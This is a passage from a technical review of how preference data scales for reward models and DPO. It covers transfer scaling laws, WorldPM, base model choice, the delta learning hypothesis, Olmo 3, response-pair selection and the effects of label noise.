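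*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) adds a limit to how far the benefit can shrink. With p for the number of pretraining tokens and f for the amount of fine-tuning data, its law has the form

loss = (A/p^α + G) / f^β + E

G is the transfer gap, the part of the task that no amount of the same pretraining can teach. Doubling f reduces the loss by (A/p^α + G)(1 − 2^−β)/f^β. As p grows, this reduction falls towards a floor set by G. If A/p^α and G are equal today, unlimited further pretraining would halve the benefit of each doubling. If G is zero, the benefit would shrink towards zero as p grows.

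These laws predict that strong models gain less from tasks that resemble their earlier training and keep gaining where the transfer gap is large. None of the four papers tests preference pairs, though, and Hernandez and colleagues doubt how far their results extend to supervised or reinforcement learning. They also found an exception in their own setting, where the smallest pretrained models did worse than models trained from scratch when given large amounts of Python, as if pretraining had left them in a state that was hard to train them out of.

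### Evidence for the claim from 2024

The most direct support comes from Shen and colleagues, although their models are now old. They trained reward models from OPT (350 million parameters), TinyLlama (1 billion), and the pretrained-only and chat versions of Llama 2 (7 billion). The data came from HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and an early release of arena votes, in sets of 30,000 to 200,000 pairs. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, both 7B models gained less from each doubling of the training data than the smaller models did, and this held for all four datasets. Meta had already used part of HH-RLHF to train the chat version, but the pattern also appeared on datasets released after Llama 2.

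There are two reasons for caution. The three model sizes come from three different families, so pretraining data and methods changed along with size. The test labels also limit how high any model can score. Shen and colleagues cite 73% agreement between annotators on general instructions. A stronger model starts closer to that limit, so its score has less room to rise even if the model still has plenty to learn about which responses are better.

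In the same experiments, however, RewardBench scores were mostly flat, and Shen and colleagues report that this held across model sizes. If small models also fail to gain, the strength of the base model cannot explain the flat scores. The content of the datasets is a more likely explanation.

Another of their experiments does fit the idea that stronger models gain less. They selected pairs whose two responses differed clearly in content and compared them with random samples of the same size. The selected pairs often improved the 350-million-parameter model but made little difference to models with a billion parameters or more.

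The main evidence for policies comes from Hou and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to train policies with 9 billion to 200 billion parameters while keeping the reward model fixed. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on mathematics, coding and science questions fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. They saw the same decline with a 200-billion-parameter reward model.

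However, this gain comes from a whole training stage, and the number of preference pairs used to train the reward model never changed. Larger policies also start with higher scores and make subtler mistakes, which a fixed reward model may miss. Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model limit the larger policies. If so, more or better pairs might help large policies more than small ones.

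In the same paper, a stronger base model got more out of the same data. Hou and colleagues trained reward models with 9 billion and 32 billion parameters on identical data and used each to improve the same 9-billion-parameter policy. When the policy wrote four responses per prompt, its average over five benchmarks rose from 50.7 to 52.3 with the smaller reward model and to 53.5 with the larger. On AlignBench, which tests general conversation, however, the smaller reward model gave clearly better results. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one had fitted the noise in human preferences.

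### Fifteen million forum pairs

*WorldPM* is the largest open test of reward models across several model sizes and amounts of data. Each pair consists of two answers to the same public forum post with different net votes. The team first trained Qwen2.5 7B on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. Accuracy on RewardBench was 84.4% with StackExchange, 77.0% with Reddit and 69.0% with Quora. Pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave 83.3%, so the model was learning something more general than the subject matter.

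The team then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million StackExchange pairs, using each pair once. They tracked the loss on twelve outside test sets, which fall into three groups.

Three test sets measure the ability to spot factual errors, missing parts or irrelevant content in well-written responses. Loss on these sets fell as a power law in the number of preference pairs at all three model sizes, so extra pairs still helped when the base model was stronger.

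**Recognizing correct answers.** Six test sets cover mathematics, coding, knowledge and following exact instructions. The 1.5B model failed to generalize to any of them. The 7B model improved slightly on one coding set and on instruction following, but got worse on harder sets, including the graduate-level science questions of GPQA. Only the 72B model improved consistently on all six. On these sets, the strongest model gained the most from more data, contrary to the claim.

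Three test sets measure how well the models match people's tastes, using labels from arena voters, trained annotators and GPT-4. Loss soon stopped falling or even rose with more data at every model size, and the 72B model did no better than the 7B one.

The team attributes part of this last result to style. For each pair, they measured the difference in length and in the number of lists, headers and bold phrases, then fitted the best combination of these differences and the reward model's scores. The reward models relied on style more than the forum voters did, but this reliance tended to weaken with more data and larger models. Arena voters and GPT-4 still rewarded style, so a model that had learned to ignore it lost accuracy on their labels. Once the team accounted for style, the 72B model beat the 7B one on the human labels. But more training data still brought no improvement, and the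 team does not explain why.

The amount of data worth using also depended on the judge. When the 72B reward model picked the best of 256 responses from a 7B policy, results on AlpacaEval peaked at 600,000 pairs, while results on Arena-Hard improved until about 10 million. Both benchmarks use a language model as judge, but only Arena-Hard's instructions specify concise answers.

### Larger models gained more from larger open datasets

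The second half of *WorldPM* comes closer to what a team with a strong base model and open data would do. The researchers trained the 7B and 72B models on three open datasets: HelpSteer2 with about 7,000 pairs, UltraFeedback with about 100,000, and a mix from the RLHFlow project with about 800,000. They ran each experiment with and without first training on the 15 million forum pairs. The table averages the paper's style-controlled scores and shows the change in accuracy, in points, when the 800,000-pair dataset replaces the 7,000-pair one.

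| Kind of test | Tests | 7B | 72B | 7B after forum pairs | 72B after forum pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 8 | +5.1 | +8.4 | +4.1 | +4.0 |
| Flawed answers | 3 | +2.9 | +2.9 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| People's tastes | 3 | +2.7 | +1.8 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| Safety | 4 | −2.0 | −2.2 | −2.7 | −3.5 |

The datasets differ in content as well as size, so a single column does not isolate the effect of adding pairs. Comparing columns is fairer because the datasets are the same for every model. On correct answers, the 72B model gained over three points more than the 7B model. It also gained more on seven of the eight tests. The exception was RewardBench's reasoning section, where the 72B model already scored 96.65% with 7,000 pairs.

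Earlier training on forum pairs had the opposite effect from size. It halved the 72B model's gain on correct answers, and the larger dataset no longer helped at all on flawed answers. Consistent with the Python experiments, the value of more pairs fell with earlier training on similar material but not with greater size.

Training on the forum pairs before fine-tuning raised the 72B model's average score on the eight tests of correct answers by 5.2 points when the fine-tuning used 7,000 pairs, by 3.3 when it used 100,000 and by 0.8 when it used 800,000. For the 7B model, the corresponding gains were 2.6, 2.1 and 1.6. On one coding test, the forum pairs raised the 72B model's score from 70.5% to 78.8% when it was then fine-tuned on HelpSteer2, but only from 82.3% to 82.4% when it was fine-tuned on the RLHFlow mix.

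The claim looks better supported when each reward model is used to choose the best of 64 responses from an instruction-tuned policy of its own size. Without forum training, increasing the data from 7,000 to 800,000 pairs raised the style-controlled Arena-Hard score by 7.7 points at 7B and 2.6 at 72B. But the larger policy started at 88.5, so it had little room to improve. The policy and reward model also grew together, so the comparison cannot show which of them caused the smaller gain.

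At least one strong policy did benefit from the forum pairs in reinforcement learning. The team trained QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with each of two 72B reward models built on the same in-house preference data, one of which had first been trained on the forum pairs. That earlier training raised the policy's score from 56.6 to 64.5 on an internal coding benchmark and from 73.5 to 78.1 on creative writing, but only from 90.9 to 91.0 on AlpacaEval.

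### "More capable" is not one scale

A base model's size is only a rough guide to how useful it is for preference training. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, all on the small HelpSteer2 dataset. Within groups of similar size, the best model beat the usual choice, Llama 3, by 3% to 14%. Many standard benchmarks had a correlation of 0.8 or more with reward-model accuracy, but none was good at identifying the best few base models. A combination of two coding tests, a toxicity test, an instruction-following test and the number of parameters did better.

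The base model's training stage also matters, and later stages that make a model a better assistant can make it a worse starting point for a reward model. Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from successive versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The pretrained-only version reached 72.9% on RewardBench. The Tülu 3 version after SFT reached 84.2%, but the version after DPO fell to 81.6%, and the finished model, which also had reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, fell to 80.2%. On the reasoning section, the finished model scored slightly below the pretrained-only one.

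With the same preference pairs, adding SFT raised accuracy on RewardBench's harder chat section from 53.7% to 70.8%. A weak base model's low score may therefore reflect a lack of SFT, and adding more pairs would be an inefficient way to make up for it. Ahrabian and colleagues used only one small dataset for each training method, so their results show how well each model performs with little data, but not how quickly it improves with more.

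Base models with similar scores can also differ in what the preference pairs have to correct. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave more weight to words about achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma gave more to words about love and relationships. The pretrained-only versions already showed the same difference.

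Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on identical pairs. Larger datasets narrowed the gap between the two, but closing most of it took about 100,000 pairs. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from both after training on that many. General pairs may therefore improve a benchmark score only a little while slowly changing something the benchmark does not measure.

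### Experiments that vary both strength and data

Few experiments from 2026 vary both the strength of the base model and the number of preference pairs. Christian and colleagues do, with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, but they measure values instead of accuracy and compare models of similar size. They list scaling laws for model size and data as future work. Aouad and colleagues also vary both, but they compare how well the same type of curve fits each size of reward model, not how steep the curves are.

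Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, vary the judge from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and the policy from 0.6 to 8 billion, but keep the preference data fixed at about 22,000 pairs of stories. A larger reference model trained on Reddit votes labeled the pairs. The judges are language models that write a verdict, so there is no new layer to train. For a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before its verdict, training on the pairs raised agreement with the reference model from 60.0% to 83.2%. The judge had evidently learned little of this particular taste in fiction from pretraining, so training on pairs that matched it still helped a lot.

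Gains in judge accuracy did not reliably carry over to the policy. Raychev and colleagues used the judges to label fresh responses during DPO training and rated the results with the reference model. Judges that reason first were more accurate at every size, but judges that answer directly produced better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. Some earlier versions of a reasoning judge also produced better policies than later, more accurate versions. A flat or rising accuracy curve for a strong judge is therefore weak evidence of how more data would affect the policy.

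The experiments that vary both model size and amount of data also use base models much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, so applying the claim to the strongest models is an extrapolation.

### The skills for which the claim holds

The claim of diminishing returns holds best for ordinary conversational quality. With 7,000 preference pairs, both the 7B and the 72B model in *WorldPM* scored above 97% on RewardBench's basic chat section, and 800,000 pairs added less than a point. Adding general preference data also does little on broader tests of taste, but weaker models often level off too, so the strength of the base model only partly explains this. Pairs labelled by the same judges as the test can still help considerably.

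The claim that stronger base models gain less from open preference data does not generally hold for reward models judging mathematics, code and factual knowledge. Larger models gained more from larger datasets, unless they had already been trained on millions of similar pairs. With the same exception, model size made no difference to the gain in spotting flawed answers. For policies, some evidence suggests that stronger models gain less on reasoning tasks, but no experiment here separates the strength of the policy from the limits of its reward model.

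Safety depends more on the dataset than on the base model. On a test of harmlessness, replacing HelpSteer2 with the RLHFlow mix lowered accuracy by 9.9 points with the 7B base model and by nearly as much, 9.0 points, with the stronger 72B model.

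## How the quality gap within a pair limits what a strong model learns

Most open preference data is older than the models that teams now train on it, so its responses are often worse than what those models already write. For example, 14 of the 17 models that wrote UltraFeedback's responses ranked below Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small model from 2024, on LMArena's public leaderboard (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025, *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*). What a strong model can learn from such data depends on the quality gap, or how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one.

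### Weak responses can hurt as examples and help as contrasts

Geng and colleagues removed every response by the three higher-ranked models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and WizardLM-70B) from UltraFeedback and called the rest UltraFeedback-Weak. They then trained two instruction-tuned Llama models on it. SFT on the chosen responses lowered the 3B model's average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0 and the 8B model's from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the preference pairs instead raised the 3B model's average from 57.8 to 59.0 and the 8B model's from 63.9 to 64.5.

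SFT makes the chosen response more likely, including its weaknesses, so the trained model drifts towards the level of the model that wrote the response. DPO trains on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, so weaknesses they share largely cancel out.

The 8B model lost more from SFT and gained less from DPO, as one would expect if old data loses value as base models improve. But two models are too few to establish a trend with size, and their DPO gains differ by only 0.6 points.

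The delta learning hypothesis generalizes from this result. Let μ(x, y) be the quality of response y to prompt x. The hypothesis is that there are natural preference pairs, with μ(x, chosen) > μ(x, rejected), that meet two conditions:

1. The chosen response is no better than what the model can already write, so SFT on it hurts or at best does nothing.
2. Preference training on the pair lifts the model above the quality of the chosen response.

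The claim is that such pairs exist, not that every pair with a quality gap helps or that the gain is large.

Geng and colleagues tested the idea by defining quality as the number of bold section headings in a response, which is easy to measure. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct averaged 5.9 headings per response.

| Training | Responses used | Headings after training |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 headings | 24.6 |
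| SFT | 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on responses with three headings lowered the heading count, while DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. The two control runs show that the direction of the gap caused the rise. The experiment also shows that this kind of training can go too far, because a pair indicates whether to add or remove headings but not how many are enough.

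In a second experiment, the pairs differed in ordinary response quality. Geng and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer 50,000 prompts, then trained it to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model. The chosen answers were on average no better than what the model could already produce, because it had written them. The benchmark average still rose from 63.9 to 64.3. From the same 63.9 baseline, SFT on the same answers lowered the average to 62.7, and preference training with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. This is the cleanest evidence for the hypothesis on real tasks, but the gain is small.

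### Matching Tülu 3 with two small models

The Tülu 3 recipe takes its chosen responses from a pool of mostly large models, with GPT-4o as judge. Geng and colleagues used the same prompts and the same 8B SFT model, but had Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct write every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct write every rejected one, with no judge to compare them. DPO on these pairs raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 data. For another model, OLMo 2 7B, pairs from the same two generators gave an average of 55.0, compared with 54.8 for the preference data made for that model.

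The smaller model sometimes writes the better answer, so the size rule mislabels some pairs. GPT-4o agreed with the rule on 80.5% of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave 62.9, so replacing the labels on the other fifth brought no overall gain.

Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the chosen responses, has about the same average score as the model it helped to train, but it scores 63.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with that model's initial 31.2. The trained model's rise to 42.6 may therefore be ordinary learning from a better teacher. IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, provides better evidence that a model can improve with a weaker teacher. The trained model went from 71.3 to 78.6, although Qwen 2.5 3B scores only 64.0.

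Geng and colleagues tested how large the gap needs to be by making 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated a sample of each model's responses from 1 to 5. Results after DPO improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Raising the quality of the chosen responses also stopped helping much once the model that wrote them was as strong as the model in training. Tülu 3's data was already past both thresholds, which would explain why its chosen responses brought no advantage despite scoring much higher on GPT-4o's scale (4.44, against 3.98).

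Two of the 21 datasets made the model worse. Both paired chosen responses from the 72B model with rejected responses from either the 32B or the 14B model. During training, the chosen and rejected responses both became less likely. Geng and colleagues suspect that this drop does most harm when both responses are much better than what the model being trained can write, because that model then learns to avoid good behaviour.

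The chosen response in a pair can also be worse than the rejected one on skills that nobody checked. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak (trick into answering harmful requests) than the 1.5B version. After DPO on pairs of their responses, the Tülu model's average score for resisting jailbreaks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Tülu 3's own data also lowered it, to 79.1, so the prompts may be part of the cause.

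### Why a gap between two poor teachers can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. Each input x is a list of d random numbers, and its correct label is 1 if the dot product of x with an ideal vector θ* is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. A model is another vector θ, which labels inputs by the same rule. Its error rate depends only on its angle to θ*:

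error rate = angle / π

Let α be the cosine of that angle, so a perfect model has α = 1. The student's value is α₀, the better teacher's is α_c, and the worse teacher's is α_r. Both teachers may be worse than the student. For each input, training makes the student more likely to give the better teacher's label and less likely to give the worse teacher's label.

When the teachers agree on an input, the two effects cancel and the student learns nothing from it. Averaged over all inputs, the student moves in the direction

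v = θ_c/|θ_c| − θ_r/|θ_r|

The part of v that points along θ* has length α_c − α_r. This is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, however poor both are. The rest of v comes from the teachers' errors, and it does harm where it lines up with the student's own errors. The student improves at first if

κ = (α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀ · (overlap of the student's errors with the errors in v) > 0

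Under the theorem, α₀ rises with high probability by at least order κ² if κ is positive, d is large enough and training stops at the right time. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so the overlap is close to zero for most pairs of teachers. When the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of teacher pairs improve the student once d exceeds 2,000.

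The factor 1 − α₀² makes returns diminish as the student gets stronger. It is 0.35 for a student with 80% accuracy and 0.024 for one with 95%, so the same two teachers give the stronger student about one-fourteenth as much useful signal.

The size of the gain also depends on whether the teachers make the same mistakes. Suppose their errors are unrelated to the student's, and training follows the exact average direction and stops at the best moment. If the two teachers' errors are unrelated to each other, the geometry limits the 80% student to 80.2%. If the teachers' errors point in the same direction, most of them cancel in v, and the student can reach about 87%. A student at 95% would gain only about 0.2 points even with teachers whose errors point in the same direction. This may be one reason to choose both teachers from the same model family, since they probably share many faults.

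Stopping at the right time matters because a student that trains too long ends up pointing along v. If the errors are unrelated, that would leave it at about 57% accuracy, far below where it started. The theorem covers only a linear model and a simplified loss in which pairs never lose weight, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not predictions for language models.

### Olmo 3: a use for responses that no longer worked in SFT

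*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a family of openly documented models from the Allen Institute for AI. After SFT on about 2.3 million examples, imitation had stopped helping the 7B reasoning model. An intermediate version averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. Further SFT on responses from Qwen3 32B lowered the average to 64.5, with a drop on every benchmark.

The team then kept those responses as the chosen ones and paired them with responses from Qwen3 0.6B, a far weaker model. DPO on these pairs raised the average to 72.9. The gain was largest on mathematics and code. The score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 58.8 to 66.3, but IFEval fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

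Qwen3 32B averages 83.2 on these benchmarks, well above the model in training, so the model is not learning from weak responses. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that SFT failed because the new responses were worse than the examples the model had already seen. Responses that could not improve the model through SFT could still improve it as one half of a preference pair, which is useful for a team facing a plateau.

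The gain also lasted through the next stage, reinforcement learning on a mix of tasks, many with checkable answers. In single runs, the model scored 74.1 after that stage if it had first been trained with DPO, and 71.9 if it had not.

The team's non-reasoning 7B model is a closer parallel to adding open data. DPO on the older OLMo 2 preference data raised its average on nine benchmarks from 51.9 to 55.5. When the team updated the recipe, using stronger models to write the responses and replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as judge, the average was 55.4. Ettinger and colleagues attributed the lack of improvement to the new generators, which were so uniformly good that the chosen and rejected responses hardly differed, although the scores alone would suggest saturation.

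The average rose when the rejected responses were worse. It reached 56.3 when weak models contributed to every set of responses, and 57.4 when the lowest-rated response was always rejected. Pairing responses from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, without a judge, gave 57.6. Combining the judged pairs with the Qwen3 pairs gave 60.4, so the model evidently learned different things from the two kinds.

Even with a large quality gap, adding more pairs helped only up to a point. Scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles improved up to about 75,000 to 100,000 Qwen3 pairs, then stalled or fell, while scores on the 2024 AIME kept rising for longer. The team therefore tuned the number of pairs like any other training setting.

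### What else a fixed pair of generators teaches

In October 2026, a test on more base models gave much less favourable results. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) started from a preference mix made for OLMo 2 1B, in which a language model judged responses from many models. It kept the prompts but replaced the responses with new ones from one larger and one smaller model. The table shows the change, in points, in the average score over seven benchmarks after DPO on each dataset. All six base models were already instruction-tuned, and the new pairs used Qwen3 4B's responses as preferred and Qwen3 0.6B's as rejected.

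| Base model | Score before | Varied, judged mix | Single pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 40.19 | +3.18 | +0.15 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 45.42 | +3.83 | +1.64 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 35.98 | +2.64 | −1.02 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 44.48 | +1.14 | −2.99 |
| Mistral 7B | 43.93 | +0.52 | −0.71 |
| Aya 23 8B | 37.50 | +1.77 | +0.76 |

They also trained OLMo 2 1B after SFT, the model the mix was designed for. The mix raised the average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while five single pairs changed it by −0.88 to +0.67 points, with a mean of −0.14.

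The varied mix helped the three larger models less than the three smaller ones, but gains did not consistently fall as starting scores rose. Gemma 2 2B had both the highest starting score and the largest gain. The models also come from different families and years, so the table is weak evidence that stronger policies gain less.

Curci and colleagues explain the failure of single pairs by cues that reveal which model wrote a response. Take any feature that has nothing to do with quality, such as bullet points. Let p_c be the share of the larger model's responses that have it, and p_r the share for the smaller model. A guesser who sees only this feature can identify the chosen response with accuracy

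accuracy = 1/2 + |p_c − p_r| / 2

Suppose the larger model writes every chosen response and uses bullet points in 80% of them, while the smaller model writes every rejected response and uses them in 30%. A guesser who picks the response with bullet points, and chooses at random when both or neither have them, is right 75% of the time. Adding more pairs from the same two models doesn't change these percentages, so the shortcut remains however large the dataset becomes. When many models generate responses and a judge ranks them, the model that uses more bullet points sometimes writes the rejected response, which makes bullet points a less useful cue.

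The cues to which model wrote a response were easy to find. Qwen3 4B wrote the longer response in 82% of its pairs with the 0.6B model, while the chosen response was longer in 55% of pairs in the original mix. For one pair of generators, a simple classifier using only 11 formatting features perfectly separated chosen from rejected responses to school mathematics problems. During training, models ranked the single-pair data correctly about 27% more often than the varied mix but improved less on benchmarks, as one would expect if they were learning to recognize which model wrote each response.

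Adding generators without a judge helped somewhat. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three levels by benchmark score and always chose the response from the higher level. Compared with the average single pair, this raised the gain from 0.55 to 1.45 points for Qwen2 1.5B and from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma 2 2B, but it made no difference for Mistral 7B. The original mix was still clearly better for every model, but it also had a judge, so it is unclear how much of its advantage comes from variety. Curci and colleagues also never removed the formatting cues directly, so the proposed cause is plausible but unproven.

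It is not clear why single pairs worked so well for Geng and colleagues. Their average includes AlpacaEval 2, where their best pair brought its largest gain, but it would still have risen by more than four points without that test. Length may be part of the answer. Their chosen responses were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones, so a preference for longer text would not have helped the model tell them apart. However, Curci and colleagues also got poor results from two pairs of OLMo 2 models in which neither side was usually longer. A team should therefore test a single pair of generators on its own base model before relying on that pair.

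### The worst response is not always the best one to reject

Many teams avoid old responses by sampling several new ones from the policy itself, scoring them with a reward model, and pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that drawing more samples can make the trained model worse, even though it should produce better chosen responses and wider gaps. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, best-over-worst pairs from 400 samples per prompt gave a length-controlled win rate of 42.0% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with a published result of 48.2% with five samples.

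Xiao and colleagues took 200 responses per prompt and marked seven points in their rewards: the lowest, the highest, the mean, and one and two standard deviations above and below it. They trained four base models on each of the 21 possible pairings. The best results usually came from pairing a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean with a rejected one two below it, which gave 48.2% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Moving the rejected response to one standard deviation above the mean lowered the result to 34.6%. A narrow gap reduced performance far more than an extreme one.

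Of the six pairings that Xiao and colleagues tracked, pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest produced the lowest training loss but not the best benchmark result. They suspect overfitting. Their remedy is to choose the highest-scoring response from all the samples but reject the lowest of only five. In a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, while the lowest of 400 is almost three below, so the rule avoids extreme failures that the policy would almost never produce. With 400 samples, this method reached 49.1%, about one point more than the published result with five, for 80 times as much sampling.

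The Olmo 3 team got better results by using the worst response as the rejected one, which seems to conflict with this, but the response pools probably explain the difference. The worst of a few responses from models of mixed strength is often a typical answer from a weak model, whereas the worst of 400 responses from one model is a rare failure.

### Easy pairs, hard pairs and the strength of the model

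Studies also disagree about which existing pairs to keep. Some favour easy pairs, in which one response has a much higher reward than the other, and others favour hard pairs, in which the difference is small. In 2026, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues tried to settle this in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* by assuming access to an ideal reward model that measures the difference correctly. They compared easy and hard pairs for training reward models, for DPO, and for a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO.

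Easy pairs gave better results throughout, especially for smaller base models, even when the reward estimates were noisy. The easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat the full dataset. By comparison, the formula that Bai and colleagues fitted predicts that cutting a reward model's training data to a random fifth would lower its accuracy by about 2.4 points.

Pairs that a reward model already ranks correctly would add little, but easy pairs in this sense may not be among them. Early in training, clear examples may be the quickest way to learn what separates good responses from bad ones.

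The advantage of easy pairs may well shrink as base models improve. Wibisono and colleagues found it was largest in smaller models, which agrees with Shen and colleagues' results on pairs with clearly different responses. Neither result shows that hard pairs become the better choice for the strongest models. A team with a strong base model can test this with little compute by training separate models on the easiest fifth of its data, the hardest fifth and a random fifth, and comparing them with a model trained on the full set.

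## Wrong labels and the effect of cleaning open datasets

Sorting pairs into easy and hard only makes sense if their labels are right. When a good reward model scores the rejected response higher, the pair may be subtle, or its label may be wrong. Open datasets contain many such pairs. Djuhera and colleagues scored the responses in five of them with an independent reward model. In four of the five, the scores matched the label on only 70% to 80% of pairs.

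Scores stay flat when wrong labels in the test set hide progress or wrong labels in the training data limit it. In both cases, the team may conclude that more preference pairs would be useless.

### How wrong test labels shrink a gain

Suppose a reward model picks the truly better response with probability a, and a share e of the test labels is wrong. The test counts the model as correct when the model and the label are both right, and also when both are wrong. If the model's mistakes have nothing to do with the label errors, these two cases have probabilities a(1 − e) and (1 − a)e, so

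measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

With e = 0.25, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 70.0%, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 72.5%. The better model makes half as many mistakes, but its score is only 2.5 points higher, and even a perfect model would score 75%. The wrong labels also add noise. If each model gets its own random sample of test pairs, telling these two apart with the same certainty takes about 12 times as many pairs as with perfect labels.

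Agreement rates give a rough estimate of e, but counting every disagreement as a label error overstates it. Shen and colleagues cite 73% agreement between annotators. Two annotators who each err independently 16% of the time would agree that often, because 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73, so 27% disagreement is consistent with a 16% error rate. The agreement that Djuhera and colleagues measured also reflects mistakes by their reward model. If that model is right 85% of the time, the same reasoning gives label-error rates between 7% and 21%. Some disagreement also reflects real differences in taste, which checking the labels would not remove.

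The formula fails when the training and test labels share a bias. A reward model that learns the bias can then score higher than its true accuracy, while one that ignores it loses points, so better training data can lower the score. The 72-billion-parameter model in *WorldPM* lost points by ignoring the bias in labels that rewarded style.

### How wrong training labels flatten the curve

Random errors in the training labels do surprisingly little damage to accuracy. In 2024, Shen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in randomly selected pairs from the four open datasets in their scaling experiments, then retrained their reward models. They report that accuracy held up until they had flipped 30% to 40% of the labels. At 30%, models trained on UltraFeedback or arena votes kept 92% to 95% of their best accuracy, while those trained on HH-RLHF or PKU-SafeRLHF kept 79% to 94%.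 These percentages are less impressive than they look, because guessing gives 50% accuracy. A model that kept 79% of a best accuracy of 70% would score about 55%.

Meanwhile, the models became less confident as the share of flipped labels rose, with the predicted probability that the chosen response wins moving towards 0.5. The formula for test labels explains this too. If people prefer a response with probability p, and a share e of the labels is flipped, the labels favour that response with probability p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. Training moves the model's prediction towards this probability. With p = 0.95 and e = 0.3, it is 0.68, and the difference between the two responses' scores shrinks from 2.9 to 0.75. The better response still gets the higher score as long as e is below one half, so accuracy, which depends only on which score is higher, does not change.

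The size of the difference matters in reinforcement learning. In the ideal policy with the penalty weight β set to 1, a difference of 2.9 multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse one by 19, while a difference of 0.75 about doubles them. A weaker penalty could make up for this if every difference shrank equally, but real label errors are likely to cluster in some topics, so the policy would learn mostly about the topics with clean labels. Best-of-N sampling is affected less because it uses only the order of the scores.

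Calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, is no more reliable as a check, because a model that gives every pair a probability of 50% has no calibration error. With UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels reduced the calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086, because the model trained on the original labels had been overconfident.

Random errors mainly waste data. When two responses are close in quality and the error rate is e, measuring the preference between them with the same precision takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, or four times as many at e = 0.25. On the curve fitted by Bai and colleagues, cutting the data to a quarter lowers accuracy by only about two points, so removing random errors from a large dataset should raise accuracy by only a few points.

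Systematic errors can reduce accuracy far more than random ones. If a judge always prefers the longer answer, more labels from that judge reinforce that wrong rule in the reward model. These errors do not average out, so accuracy levels off at a limit set by the bias.

Wrong labels also account for a larger share of the training update as a model improves. If a reward model ranks every pair correctly with 95% confidence and 10% of the labels are wrong, each correctly labelled pair has a weight of 0.05 in the update and each wrongly labelled pair has a weight of 0.95. The wrong labels then supply about two thirds of the total weight. Once training has lowered the model's confidence to 90%, which matches the share of correct labels, more pairs of this kind add nothing, although the model might still learn a lot from correct labels on harder pairs. A stronger base model reaches this point after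 fewer pairs.

### A curated set of 80,000 pairs

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) at Skywork AI made an early case for cleaning in *Skywork-Reward*. They started with 378,000 pairs from seven open datasets. About 93% came from Magpie, a family of synthetic datasets for which Llama models wrote both the prompts and the responses. An existing reward model had already scored these responses. They ranked the pairs by the average score of their two responses, then kept the top 30% in mathematics and in code and the top 10% of everything else.

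They treated a safety dataset differently because adding all its adversarial pairs, in which the prompt tries to trick the model, harmed general performance more than it improved safety. They kept only the adversarial pairs that an earlier version of their reward model ranked correctly. This may have removed wrong labels, but it must also have removed some hard pairs with correct labels.

The table shows scores on the first RewardBench for two instruction-tuned base models.

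| Training data | Pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow mix | about 700,000 | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| Seven datasets, unfiltered | 378,000 | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| Seven datasets, filtered | about 80,000 | 92.5 | 93.8 |

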